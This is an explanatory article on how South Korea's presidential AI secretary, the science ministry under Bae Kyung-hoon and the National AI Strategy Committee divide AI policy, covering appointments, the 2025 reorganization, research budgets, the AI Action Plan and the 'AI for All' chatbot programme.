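# South Korea's presidential AI secretary and Bae Kyung-hoon's science ministry: how they divide AI policy

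## The three offices and the people appointed to them

Three offices have run AI policy in South Korea since 2025. The Senior Presidential Secretary for AI Future Planning, or AI secretary, works on the president's staff. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or science ministry, carries out programs. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, brings ministers together with people from companies and universities. Some English-language sources call the committee the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

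President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has pledged to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Oh (2025), in *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*, cited a 2024 index by the British firm Tortoise Media that ranked the country sixth, with 27.3 points against 100 for the United States and 53.9 for China. Oh, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, thought that even third place would be hard to reach because digital industries tend to reward only the winner. He suggested that the country use its factories to pursue "physical AI", meaning software that works through robots and other hardware.

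### What each kind of office can do

A senior presidential secretary is an aide who advises the president on a particular field and presses the ministries on the president's behalf. The secretary heads no ministry, and so has no ministry budget and cannot issue regulations. The AI secretary reports to the chief of staff for policy, not directly to the president, according to The Korea Times (2025).

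The AI secretary's remit also extends beyond AI. 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* (roughly, "The AI Future Planning secretary is not just an 'AI secretary'"), lists one aide under the post for national AI policy and others for scientific research, population, and climate, environment and energy.

A minister has much more to work with, namely a staff, a budget and the laws in the ministry's field, and has to answer for all of it to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. That starts before the appointment. Ministerial nominees go through a confirmation hearing, although the president can appoint them whether or not the Assembly approves, as Xinhua's *S. Korean president nominates new cabinet, presidential office officials* (2026) explains. It continues with the Assembly's audits of the ministries, where lawmakers question ministers in person. 곽 (2026), in *질의에 답변하는 배경훈 과기부 장관*,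 photographed the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at one of these on October 6, 2026. (Lee Hae-min, the current AI secretary, used to sit on the other side of the table. As a lawmaker on the Assembly's science committee she asked in the 2025 audit how anyone would monitor the money going to the government's AI goals.)

A minister's control of the budget is also limited. As Oh pointed out, a science minister who wants more money for laboratories first has to persuade the Ministry of Economy and Finance. Bae has had a little more influence in these negotiations since the 2025 reorganization also made him a deputy prime minister.

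A presidential committee is looser than either of these. It brings together officials and outsiders to work on one subject. Most of its members have other jobs, so the Strategy Committee has a full-time "standing" vice chair to run it from day to day. About 60 people attended its third plenary meeting on November 6, 2026, including government members, private members and the heads of agencies (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Earlier committees like this had already given people from industry a way into policy, and both men Lee Jae-myung picked in 2025 had served on them while working for companies.

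In the usual short account, which comes from the Korean technology press, the president's office coordinates across ministries, the committee sets medium- and long-term strategy, and the science ministry carries out policy (장, 2026, *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*). This is roughly right, but the people involved do not quite keep to it. The committee's current standing vice chair has said that settling disputes between ministries is also the committee's job.

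### Ha Jung-woo and the new post

President Yoon Suk Yeol added a science adviser to the presidential office, but no senior secretary was responsible for the country's AI investment and infrastructure until June 2025. On June 15, Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, gave the new post of senior secretary for AI to Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company.

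President Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said Lee wanted to give authority and responsibility to "an expert who understands the field" and to raise the country's competitiveness in AI quickly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead*. Ha had argued for a full government department devoted to AI and digital innovation, but he was given a post on the president's staff instead. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* lists 100 trillion won of AI investment and a national AI computing center among his tasks, along with the top-three goal.

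Ha, born in Busan in 1977, was the youngest of the president's senior secretaries. He earned his three computer science degrees at Seoul National University and joined Naver's research arm in 2015. He led its Clova AI Research group for three years from 2017, and in October 2020 he became head of Naver AI Lab, which did the company's longer-range research. The product most closely associated with him is HyperCLOVA X, Naver's Korean-focused large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions).

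By 2025 he was also something of a public figure. Before his appointment, he sometimes spoke at more than 40 seminars, forums and lectures a month, many of them for the government or the Assembly, and he had a reputation for criticizing officials to their faces.

### Bae Kyung-hoon and the ministry

Bae was nominated as science minister later in June. Born in Seoul in 1976, he built his career in engineering jobs at large companies. The ministry's résumé, reproduced by the Austrian science ministry (BMBWF) in *Minister of Science and ICT* (2026), lists a doctorate in computer vision from Kwangwoon University, then jobs at the defense electronics firm Samsung Thales from 2006 and the mobile carrier SK Telecom from 2011. In 2016 he moved to the LG group, where he worked at its economic research institute, mobile carrier LG Uplus and science park. He became president of LG AI Research, the group's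 AI laboratory, in 2021.

There Bae was responsible for Exaone, LG's large language model and a competitor to Naver's. A Stanford University institute put Exaone on a list of the world's notable AI models in April 2025. The government had decorated him in 2023 for bringing large AI models to market.

Kang said the administration had worked hard to recruit Bae and expected him and Ha to raise the country's AI capability together. The Assembly adopted Bae's confirmation report with little opposition, and on July 17 he became the first member of Lee's cabinet to complete the confirmation process.

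His inaugural address that day, reported in Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025), had three parts. In the first, on AI, he called for more computing power through the national computing center and a sixth national supercomputer, support for Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), a national platform for training data, and faster work on Korean AI chips. The second part dealt with research funding and the third with talent, including better treatment of researchers. Much of this takes money or a change in the law. For instance, Bae promised to amend the law to finish abolishing the preliminary feasibility studies that research projects had to pass, a change that a secretary could only have recommended.

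### The case for Korean-built AI

Ha and Bae came from rival companies but agreed on the main point, that South Korea must have its own AI models even if foreign ones are very good. The president agreed with them. Ha was the better-known advocate of this position, known as "sovereign AI". Bae argued for it at least as strongly, saying that giving up on a national foundation model would mean "abandoning a national strategic asset".

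Ha wanted the government to secure AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train large models and that companies struggle to buy in quantity, and supply them to Korean AI firms. In return, the firms would release their language models as open source so that other Korean companies could build on them. He did not think Korea could manage on its own. A week before his appointment, he wrote on Facebook that it should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence, and he suggested raising the idea at the coming G7 summit.

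Bae's version showed more of an engineer's optimism and was a bit less definite. He said Korea could build better and cheaper AI than DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models had caused a stir early in 2025. But at an event for a new data center in Ulsan on June 20, he conceded that Korean firms could not easily match the spending of the global technology companies, and said they should specialize in areas such as biology and manufacturing. He also hoped for five or six notable Korean models, which would draw talent from abroad. These aims can coexist, but they compete for the same chips and engineers, and he did not rank them in his early remarks.

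Neither Ha nor Bae was neutral, since each had spent years building the kind of model he now wanted the state to support, at a company that stood to benefit. Their argument may still be right, and later events lend it some support. In July 2026, after a year in office, Bae asked what Korean users would do if a foreign AI service suddenly stopped or its price rose twentyfold (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*). The United States had already placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026, and Ha warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The export control is decent evidence that access to the best foreign models is fragile, but it doesn't show whether Korean companies can build adequate replacements.

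### First reactions

The appointments surprised and delighted the AI industry. Cho Joon-hee, president of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association, said that very few people in the country had hands-on experience with large language models, and that Ha and Bae were the practical leaders among them, while most of the others were professors. Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* reported his remarks and similar ones from other business figures. Cho's praise deserves slightly less weight because Bae had chaired an AI policy committee at the association that same year.

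People inside the science ministry were more guarded. One official told the newspaper that ministers had usually come from universities or the civil service, and that Bae's selection had caused some surprise. Others doubted whether two men from company laboratories could lead large public organizations. The most substantive worry was that, with AI specialists in both the ministry and the president's office, nobody might speak for basic science and telecommunications, which the ministry also oversees.

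Scientists had reason to be nervous because the Yoon government had sharply cut university budgets for basic research in 2024, in the name of breaking up an "R&D cartel". The cuts led some graduate students to change careers. Yoon later promised to restore overall research spending, but the small grants that support individual researchers had still not recovered when Bae took over. Oh reported his colleagues' fears but did not fully share them. He thought AI was important enough to justify favoring it temporarily, and that someone from the private sector might do some good in a research system where officials fund safe projects because they fear audits.

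Bae came close to answering this in his inaugural address. He called basic research "the seed of innovation" and promised it stable, predictable and larger support. He also promised good telecommunications service at reasonable prices, and his work for two of the country's three mobile carriers should have reassured people on that point. But the address, as Financial News reported it, gave no figure for research support, and he told staff the same day that the ministry's "first mission" was to create AI for each field of basic science. This might not have eased the concerns of scientists who worried that their research would become secondary to AI policy.

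The complaint was still around a year later, in August 2026, when the columnist 정 wrote that the science ministry was behaving like a "ministry of artificial intelligence" and that people had come to see even the population and climate aides in the AI secretary's office as serving AI. This is one columnist's impression, without budget figures, so it shows that the worry lasted but not that it was correct.

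### Who has held the posts

Two of the three posts changed hands in 2026. Ha left the president's staff in April to run for the Assembly and returned on August 31 as standing vice chair of the Strategy Committee (최 and 안, 2026, *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야*). The committee dates from September 2025, and 안 (2026) covered its first anniversary in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*. Its previous standing vice chair, Lim Moon-young, also left to run in a by-election, and Bae took on the duties in May (이, 2026, *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단*). Lee Hae-min became AI secretary on September 1 (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*).

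All three officials were in office when the press last reported on them, in November 2026. *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명* (문, 2026) referred to Lee Hae-min as AI secretary on November 2, Ha chaired the committee's plenary on November 6, and *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다* (안, 2026) quoted Bae as minister on November 25. Bae had kept his job in August when the president replaced six other ministers, according to *Lee nominates 6 ministers in Cabinet reshuffle* (Park, 2026).

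English spellings of the names vary. Ha also appears as Ha Jungwoo, Bae as Bae Kyunghoon or Bae Kyung Hoon, and Lee Hae-min as Lee Hai-min.

| Post | Holder | In office |
|---|---|---|
| AI secretary | Ha Jung-woo | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| | Vacant | April to August 2026 |
| | Lee Hae-min | Since September 1, 2026 |
| Minister of Science and ICT | Bae Kyung-hoon | Since July 17, 2025 |
| Standing vice chair, Strategy Committee | Lim Moon-young | 2025 to May 2026 |
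| | Vacant, with Bae covering the duties | May to August 2026 |
| | Ha Jung-woo | Since August 31, 2026 |

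## What the 2025 reorganization gave the science ministry

On October 1, 2025, eleven weeks after taking office, Bae also became a deputy prime minister, a rank above ordinary ministers that lets him convene and coordinate them. The reorganization expanded his ministry's AI division and put the ministry in charge of a regular meeting of ministers. It did not give the ministry control of the government's budget or of other ministries' AI programs.

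### From plan to law

The idea had bipartisan support. Choi Min-hee, the Democratic Party lawmaker who chaired the Assembly's science committee, had led a proposal for it, and Kim Moon-soo, the People Power Party's 2025 presidential candidate, also promised it, according to Asia Business Daily.

President Roh Moo-hyun had already raised the Ministry of Science and Technology to deputy prime minister rank in 2004. His successor, Lee Myung-bak, merged the ministry with education in 2008 and abolished the post. Science got a ministry separate from education again in 2013, combined with telecommunications, but the rank did not return until 2025, after a gap of 17 years (Asia Business Daily, *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years*, 2025).

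The Ministry of the Interior and Safety announced the reorganization plan on September 7, 2025. The plan abolished the post of deputy prime minister for social affairs, so there would still be two deputy prime ministers, Bae and the finance minister.

The National Assembly passed the amended Government Organization Act on September 26. The science ministry's promotion was a small part of a bitterly contested bill, which also abolished the Prosecutors' Office and took budget-making away from the Ministry of Economy and Finance. People Power Party lawmakers abstained and called it the "Government Organization Deterioration Act," according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Organization Act Passes Plenary Session Led by Ruling Party*. The Cabinet approved the amended act on September 30, and Bae's new rank took effect the next day. (The law is No. 21065, according to the Ministry of Data and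 Statistics, which it also upgraded.) The Assembly's next bill was to move the science ministry's broadcasting functions to a new commission.

### The rank and the new offices

*South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, says the ministry gained authority to "direct" other government bodies on AI policy. "Direct" is probably too strong. The ministry's own announcement, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*, describes coordination, and planning and sharing out work that needs several ministries. Neither account suggests that Bae can overrule another minister.

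The rank does get Bae into smaller meetings. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok held the first of his "3+alpha" meetings on October 2, with Kim, the finance minister and Bae as core members.

A new director-general for science, technology and AI policy cooperation works directly under Bae to strengthen his position in dealings with other ministries. The AI Policy Office replaced a smaller AI bureau and has two directors-general of its own. The director-general for AI policy planning designs policy and law, promotes the industry, works on safety and public trust, and develops talent. The director-general for AI infrastructure policy handles computing power, data and cloud services, and helps public agencies, companies and regions adopt AI.

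The ministry also set up task forces for six AI projects on September 30, with about 40 outside experts. The projects include work on public services, scientific research, training and infrastructure, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025).

Bae's most visible new tool is the Science, Technology and AI Ministers' Meeting. It too had a predecessor, which the government revived in 2018 and the Yoon administration dropped. Prime Minister Kim chaired the first new meeting on November 24, 2025. About 20 ministers and senior officials endorsed ten items, most of them about AI, according to MLex's *South Korean ministers hold inaugural AI meeting* (2025). Bae was to chair the later meetings, and by September 30, 2026 he was presiding over the 13th, as shown in 이's photograph *배경훈 부총리, 제13회 과학기술관계장관회의 주재* (2026). The ministers have therefore met slightly more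 than once a month. They have also held joint sessions with the economy ministers' meeting, as a photo page at Edaily shows.

Korean newspapers usually leave "AI" out of the meeting's name and call it the Science and Technology Ministers' Meeting (과학기술관계장관회의). Searching for it in English is also harder because Asia Business Daily's translated pages often spell Bae as "Paik" or "Baek." Some captions call him "Background Hoon" because the first two syllables of his name also spell the Korean word for background.

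### The meeting of April 30, 2026

Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026) describes seven items from the eighth meeting, which give a fair idea of what ministers do at these meetings.

| Item | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OnAI | Mobile service for the Interior Ministry's AI work platform, and its extension from 4 agencies to 47 | Discussed |
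| Data policy | High-quality data for private companies | Discussed |
| Manufacturing | Feeding workers' tacit knowledge into AI models and robots | Discussed |
| NEXT project | Concentrated support for research in strategic technologies | Approved |
| Global AI innovation hubs | Turning seven overseas IT support centers into bases for Korean AI companies | Approved |
| Drug enforcement | Technology to block narcotics smuggling | Approved |
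| Materials research | An AI platform for developing new materials | Approved |

NEXT was the biggest of these. Companies in the chosen projects can contribute less of their own money, and the projects get priority in research budgets and faster patent applications. According to the article, which is a machine translation, investment in strategic technologies will rise by more than 60 trillion won over five years. That figure may actually be the five-year total, since the government's entire research budget for 2026 is 35.3 trillion won. Twenty-three ministries and agencies had settled the underlying plan three days earlier, so most of the bargaining was probably over before the ministers met.

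Bae could bring OnAI before the other ministers at the meeting, but the platform belongs to the Interior Ministry. The science ministry was one of the four agencies already using it.

He also told the ministers that he would soon review each ministry's progress on "AX," or AI transformation, the government's term for using AI in public services and industry. He followed up at the next meeting, on May 29. Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyunghun* (2026) reports that the ministries compared their progress, technology and data in ten areas, including manufacturing, health care and farming. The meeting also took up a plan to protect private companies from AI-based cyberattacks, after concern that Anthropic's Mythos model could get through existing defenses.

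This power is modest, but a minister who knows colleagues will compare results has some reason to produce them. It depends heavily on attendance. When Oh Myung was science deputy prime minister under Roh, officials nicknamed his meetings the ones "with the highest attendance rate," according to Asia Business Daily's *Elevation Alone Is Not Enough*.

### The research budget

Bae's firmest hold on other ministries comes from an older law, the Framework Act on Science and Technology, which makes them send their research plans and budget requests through his ministry. The budget for 2028, for example, goes through these steps:

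- By October 31, 2026, ministries send their research priorities to the science and budget ministers. They also send plans for large new projects, meaning those that cost at least 100 billion won with at least 50 billion from the state.
- By January 31, 2027, they send the science minister their medium-term research plans.
- By March 15, the science minister tells them the direction and criteria for research investment.
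- By May 31, they send him their research budget requests.
- By June 30, he sends the budget minister a proposed allocation, which the presidential advisory council on science and technology has reviewed.

The budget minister must then follow the council's review when drawing up the budget, except in special cases such as a change in the overall size of government finances. The science minister also judges whether research facilities, satellites and other large construction projects are worthwhile, and can take that judgment into account when allocating funds. Some defense research can stay outside the process.

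The reorganization did not create these powers, which extend well beyond AI. The budget minister's duty to follow the review dates from 2010. The amendments of October 1, 2025 changed only the paragraphs of the budget article that name the budget minister, so they seem to do little more than update the minister's title after the finance ministry lost the budget role. Asia Business Daily expected the new rank to bring "stronger authority" over research budgets. If it did, that authority came from Bae's influence in disputes with other ministers, not from a new rule in the budget article.

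The February 2026 amendments introduced the current review of large construction projects. The government has also abolished preliminary feasibility studies for research, which Bae had promised to end in his inaugural address.

### What Bae still cannot decide

The new Ministry of Planning and Budget has drawn up the government's budget since January 2, 2026. Asia Business Daily's *MOEF to Be Split After 18 Years* describes how the ministry was formed from the old finance ministry. Bae's allocation covers only research and development, so AI programs classified as anything else go through ordinary budget talks. The research money must also fit within the total budget.

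Roh's system ran into this difficulty. His government created an office inside the science ministry to divide up research money, and it worked for a while. But the finance ministry set a spending ceiling for each ministry beforehand, and people from the finance ministry often ran the office. The arrangement gradually became less effective.

In 2025, Kwon Jae-cheol, a policy adviser to the deputy prime minister under Roh, proposed a fast track for items from the ministers' meeting. Once the president approved them, they would go straight to the government's fiscal strategy meeting, giving budget officials less chance to reorder the priorities. An Jun-mo, a professor at Korea University, proposed letting the deputy prime minister spend about 5% of the research budget independently, Asia Business Daily reported. That would be nearly 1.8 trillion won on the 2026 figures. Others wanted a contingency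 fund for needs that come up during the year, such as a shortage of equipment.

By July 2026, Bae wanted Korea to build a frontier model, one that could compete with the best in the world, alongside the national model project. Asked about the money, he said that the government was still making plans and winning support internally, as 서 reported. The delay shows that his rank was not enough to settle the matter, but it is not a sign that he is weak, because any finance minister would examine such an expensive project closely.

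Other ministries have kept their own AI work, and some have added to it. A draft rule from the Interior Ministry turned its digital government office into an "AI Government Office." The Defense Ministry created an assistant minister's post for AI and advanced technology, according to a draft decree of early 2026. Bae also shares the job of coordinating AI policy between ministries with the Strategy Committee, whose founding decree gives it that role, as Shin & Kim noted.

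### Ha's alternative

Ha had predicted some of this. In *AI War 2.0*, a book he wrote with the technology executive Han Sang-gi while still at Naver, he complained that nobody in government had authority over AI from planning to budgets and execution. He argued that an AI division inside the science ministry would not be enough, and that making the minister a deputy prime minister "means nothing without real authority" because other ministers would ignore him. Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* summarized the argument soon after the book came out, when Ha was already working for the president.

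Ha proposed a "Ministry of AI and Digital Innovation" with its own planning and budget powers. It would act as a chief AI officer for the whole government, overseeing how each ministry adopted AI, and would have a counterpart in the president's office. He thought presidential secretaries could not do this because they are "only assistants," and somebody had to take responsibility for carrying out the policy.

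The government did almost exactly what he had warned against when it put an AI division in the science ministry and raised the minister's rank. His diagnosis has held up fairly well, at least on money, but it is less clear that his remedy, a new ministry, would have worked better. It would still have had to ask the budget officials for funds, unless the law made an exception for it. Its minister would have had to deal with the same Interior and Defense ministries, each with its own AI plans, perhaps without the rank of deputy prime minister. The new ministry would also have spent its first months taking over staff and programs from the science ministry. Scientists would have benefited most clearly, because their minister would have had less AI work.

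### Has AI crowded out science?

The ministry itself has given some support to the columnist 정's complaint that it behaves like a "ministry of artificial intelligence." When Bae's rank took effect, officials wanted to call him "Deputy Prime Minister for Science, Technology, and AI," although the president's appointment letter did not mention AI. They reasoned that the post had been revived largely because of AI. 정 also worried that basic science needs planning over a decade or so, while a president with a five-year term will be tempted by quicker results.

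In reply, Bae can point to higher investment in basic research, the end of the feasibility studies and simpler research administration, all of which he presented at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers on September 1, 2026 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리, G20 혁신 장관회의 참석…AI·과학기술 협력 논의*). The ministers' meeting in May had agreed on measures to help researchers share university equipment and spend less time on paperwork. An outside review, the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), places basic research and talent alongside AI at the center of the Lee government's science policy.

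However, much of the science program also involves AI. Under its K-Moonshot plan, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), the ministry aims to use AI to double research productivity by 2030. It measures productivity by Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers, which it aims to raise from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%. It also plans to complete 12 national missions by 2035, with ten blockbuster drugs among the intended results.

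The critics are right about where the ministry focuses its attention. A record research budget makes it less likely that basic science has lost money to AI, but ruling that out would require a breakdown by field.

### Promoting AI and policing it

The science ministry is also responsible for the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents page for the Act lists an article on finding more money to promote the AI industry, as well as articles on investigations and administrative fines. The same tension between promotion and regulation exists inside the AI Policy Office, where one director-general is responsible for both promoting the industry and safety. An Jun-mo thought the deputy prime minister should mediate when one ministry wants to regulate AI and another wants to promote it, but that is harder when the deputy prime minister's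 own ministry does both.

"We cannot afford to slow AI down now," Bae wrote on September 16, 2026, in a social media post quoted by 안. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed. Bae argued that adjusting speed was a different matter for a country still catching up than for one in the lead. He feared that a gap in frontier AI would become a gap in industry and national security.

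He named deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy and changes in employment as risks, and said that safeguards had to develop faster as AI did. He said Korea should press the accelerator on research and industrial use but have brakes that work, an approach he called "speed responsibility" (속도책임) rather than speed control.

The position is reasonable for a country that trails the leaders, and slowing down alone would do little to the global pace. But most of the work Bae listed with it is about building AI: the national model project, a public AI service, a security model and a frontier model. The list also includes preparations for enforcing the AI Basic Act, and the security model might count as a safeguard. The post doesn't cover who should slow or stop a product that the ministry has paid for if it turns out to be risky.

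Keeping both jobs together has some merit, because officials who work with AI developers should understand the technology better than a new regulator would. Korean executives who responded to the post mostly wanted promotion and safety rules to advance together. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, told ZDNet Korea that the rules needed public debate and a stronger role for the country's AI safety institute. Park Ji-hwan, head of ThinkforBL, wanted research to continue but said society should decide separately how far to use the results. Park's distinction would be a sensible basis for splitting the work, with one group of officials funding models and another deciding where people may use them.

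## How work passes between the president's office, the committee and the ministry

The president's office and the Strategy Committee are usually described as setting strategy, and the science ministry as carrying it out. The ministry also passes a fair amount of work to them, because it plans its own projects before they discuss them.

### The AI secretary

The secretary starts with the president's goals and any issues the ministries cannot settle among themselves, then passes priorities to the ministries, which run the programs. Ha, who held the post for ten months, calls the office a staff organization. At a press conference on August 31, 2026, which 최 and 안 transcribed, he said that it plans the national agenda and coordinates and supports the ministries while they carry it out.

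Lee Hae-min spent many years at Google before she entered the Assembly, where she worked on the AI Basic Act and a law on AI data centers. Ha expected her to be most useful on policy and legislation. Jang said she may have to work harder to win over the ruling party and the ministries because she came from the small Rebuilding Korea Party. Some people in the industry worried that the Assembly was losing one of its better-informed members on AI just as it needed to write follow-up laws.

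Besides AI and the other fields her aides handle, her job covers biotechnology and climate technology. The president's office has moved some of this work to a new adviser for "megaprojects", Lee Won-ju, who ran energy transition policy at the climate ministry. Jang expected this to leave her more time for technology policy and coordinating ministries.

That helps with large energy and industrial projects, but probably not with population or basic science. 정 argued that a low birth rate and an aging population could change the country completely, and that the secretary should reduce such future risks as well as promote AI. The demand is reasonable, but hard for one person to meet while also chairing the government's main meeting of AI officials.

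### The CAIO council

The council of chief AI officers, or CAIO council, brings together the officers responsible for AI in each government body, usually vice ministers. The presidential decree of September 2025 that set up the Strategy Committee also created the council. Shin & Kim explain that the president picks the council's chair from the committee's members. He picked the AI secretary, so a presidential aide runs a council that belongs to the committee and meets in its offices.

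The council held its fifth meeting on October 2, 2026, its first since January. The vacancy in the secretary's office explains only part of this gap, because Ha did not leave until April.

Lee widened the council from 28 ministerial bodies to 42 by adding agencies that rank just below ministries. They include the Ministry of Data and Statistics and the Ministry of Government Legislation, which has an obvious use when many ministries are writing AI rules. According to ZDNet Korea, the meeting had four items:

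- The Strategy Committee presented a draft framework for AI legislation.
- The science ministry asked for help with "AI for All", a free AI service for the public.
- The Interior Ministry asked other ministries to put useful data into a shared government data pipeline, which had opened on September 18.
- The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, asked for stronger protection of personal data after a series of large hacks and leaks.

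Three of the four were requests for cooperation or data. But Lee told the officers that the council should settle disputes between ministries and make decisions, where previously it had mostly heard reports. 박 quoted her as saying that good policies lose speed at the walls between ministries, which she had noticed in both business and the Assembly. She also plans to hold regular meetings and take up joint projects that ministries propose.

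The council's main weakness is its members' rank. Vice ministers can agree to share data but may have to check with their ministers before giving up money or authority. Ministers meet under Bae about once a month, so a serious dispute could easily end up before him. The council seems better suited to technical problems that need many agencies to do the same thing, such as opening their data in a common format.

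### The Strategy Committee and its plan

The Strategy Committee replaced an earlier presidential committee that mostly gave advice. The decree let it set national strategy, coordinate policies and projects between ministries, and check their progress. The decree also expanded the committee from 45 to 50 members and added the ministers of defense, health, environment, labor and small business. In December 2025 the Assembly wrote the reorganization into the AI Basic Act (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*), so a decree is no longer the committee's only legal basis.

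The committee's main product is the AI Action Plan, which Ha called its biggest achievement. The committee and the science ministry issued the plan together in February 2026, and it also serves as the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. Subcommittees and task forces held about 100 meetings in three months, including a two-day debate, to produce a draft. The CAIO council also discussed the draft. The committee then briefed 330 organizations and took public comments.

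The plan divides 99 action items into 326 tasks, each with a lead body and a deadline. These are officially "policy recommendations", but they read more like instructions. Under one of them, the science ministry will secure at least 50,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, by the end of 2028.

| Lead body | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Science ministry | 121 |
| Education ministry | 32 |
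| Industry ministry | 31 |
| Interior Ministry | 25 |
| Defense Ministry | 23 |
| Health ministry | 17 |
| Small business ministry | 12 |
| Land ministry | 11 |
| National Intelligence Service | 10 |
| Strategy Committee | 9 |
| Others | 35 |

The science ministry helped issue the plan and leads 37% of its tasks, so it is both the committee's partner and the body whose work the committee checks most often.

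Some tasks pass from one body to another. Under the plan, for example, the committee was to produce a roadmap by March 2026 for finding and disclosing security flaws in software and networks. The science ministry and the National Intelligence Service then have until the end of the year to write guidelines based on the roadmap and name an agency to manage the reports. They are to pursue changes in the law in 2027.

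Another set of tasks deals with the government's structure. The committee was to work out by mid-2026 how the chief officers for technology, AI and data should divide their duties. The plan singles out Bae's ministry, because he is a deputy prime minister, to lead other ministries in turning this into an implementation plan by September and bills by December. In both cases the committee decides on the approach and the ministries do the detailed work. If the committee's roadmap were late, the ministries would have very little time.

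The committee found 288 of the 326 tasks (88%) on schedule in the first quarter of 2026, the technology news site Digital Today reported. The other 38 needed more work, so the committee said it would look at how ministries cooperate and where to find money. Only 81 tasks had deadlines in that quarter, so at least 207 of the 288 counted as on schedule were not yet due. Many of the early tasks also required only a plan, which is easier to deliver on time than a data center. The rest of 2026 is a much harder test, with 185 more deadlines.

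### How the committee gets ministries to act

When a reporter asked Ha in August what practical means the committee had to get its policies carried out, he named two. The government now includes AI in its yearly evaluation of ministries, so a ministry that neglects its AI tasks should get a worse assessment. The committee can also review AI spending and give an opinion on its importance. Ha said the committee was already discussing this year's budget with the Ministry of Planning and Budget, which retains the power to draw it up.

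The evaluation may be the more useful of the two, because it applies to every ministry and the committee already has a list of tasks to check against. But it takes place after ministries have acted, and its effect depends heavily on how much AI counts in the overall assessment, which Ha did not specify. There is also a risk that ministries will concentrate on the many tasks in the Action Plan that are easy to mark as finished.

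The committee's opinion on budgets has less force than Bae's role in research funding. It could still cover spending outside research, because Ha spoke of AI budgets in general, which would include ordinary spending on public services or training. Budget officials can ignore the opinion, but they may find that harder because the president chairs the committee.

In the autumn the committee also began to guide legislation. In its draft framework, which the CAIO council saw in October, the committee asks ministries to treat the AI Basic Act as the central law. It also aims to fill legal gaps in defense and security, make the rules predictable for companies and respond immediately when AI causes harm. The committee's plenary approved the framework on November 6 and set up seven new task forces, 박 reported. ETNews quoted Ha as saying that ministries would follow the framework when they write or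 amend their own laws.

The framework could greatly help companies that would otherwise face separate AI rules from several ministries. But it does not specify which ministry should defer when two want to regulate the same product, and the National Assembly can still pass any law it chooses.

### What the science ministry hands on

The ministry receives its tasks from the Action Plan and its priorities from the president's office, and acts on them by awarding contracts and research grants and providing computing power. Its largest AI programs are the national model project, the purchase of GPUs and the national computing center, so most of its support goes to companies and researchers.

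The ministry also sends plans back to the committee. When reporters asked Ha in August about a possible frontier AI project, he said that the science ministry was responsible for carrying it out and was presumably working on a proposal. The committee would use that proposal to discuss the project. This gives the ministry considerable influence, because whoever writes the first draft usually sets the options and estimates their costs. The committee's outside experts can object, but they work from the ministry's numbers.

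### "AI for All"

"AI for All" (모두의 AI) has passed through all three bodies in about five months. Bae presented it at the National Fiscal Strategy Meeting on July 13, 2026. 정 reported that Bae wanted everyone to be able to learn and use AI as they do the Korean alphabet and arithmetic. The plan was to launch a free chatbot built on Korean models within the year and eventually give every citizen an AI agent, software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

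Then, on August 28, the science ministry picked groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT from six applicants, according to ZDNet Korea. It plans to give them 250 billion won in 2027, including 170 billion for GPU use. Services with more users and activity will get more computing support.

That is a sensible way to spend the money, since a chatbot costs more to run the more it is used, but it also gives the companies a reason to seek more traffic. The ministry will need to watch for services that might be more valuable than their usage figures suggest, such as one that helps an elderly person apply for a benefit once a year.

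The three companies have rather different plans:

- SK Telecom will use its own model, A.X K2, and offer the service by phone call and text message as well as through an app and the web.
- KT will connect its assistant to outside services, including the web portal Daum, the fashion store Musinsa and the educational broadcaster EBS.
- Kakao will build its assistant into KakaoTalk, its messaging app, and add searches, bookings and applications.

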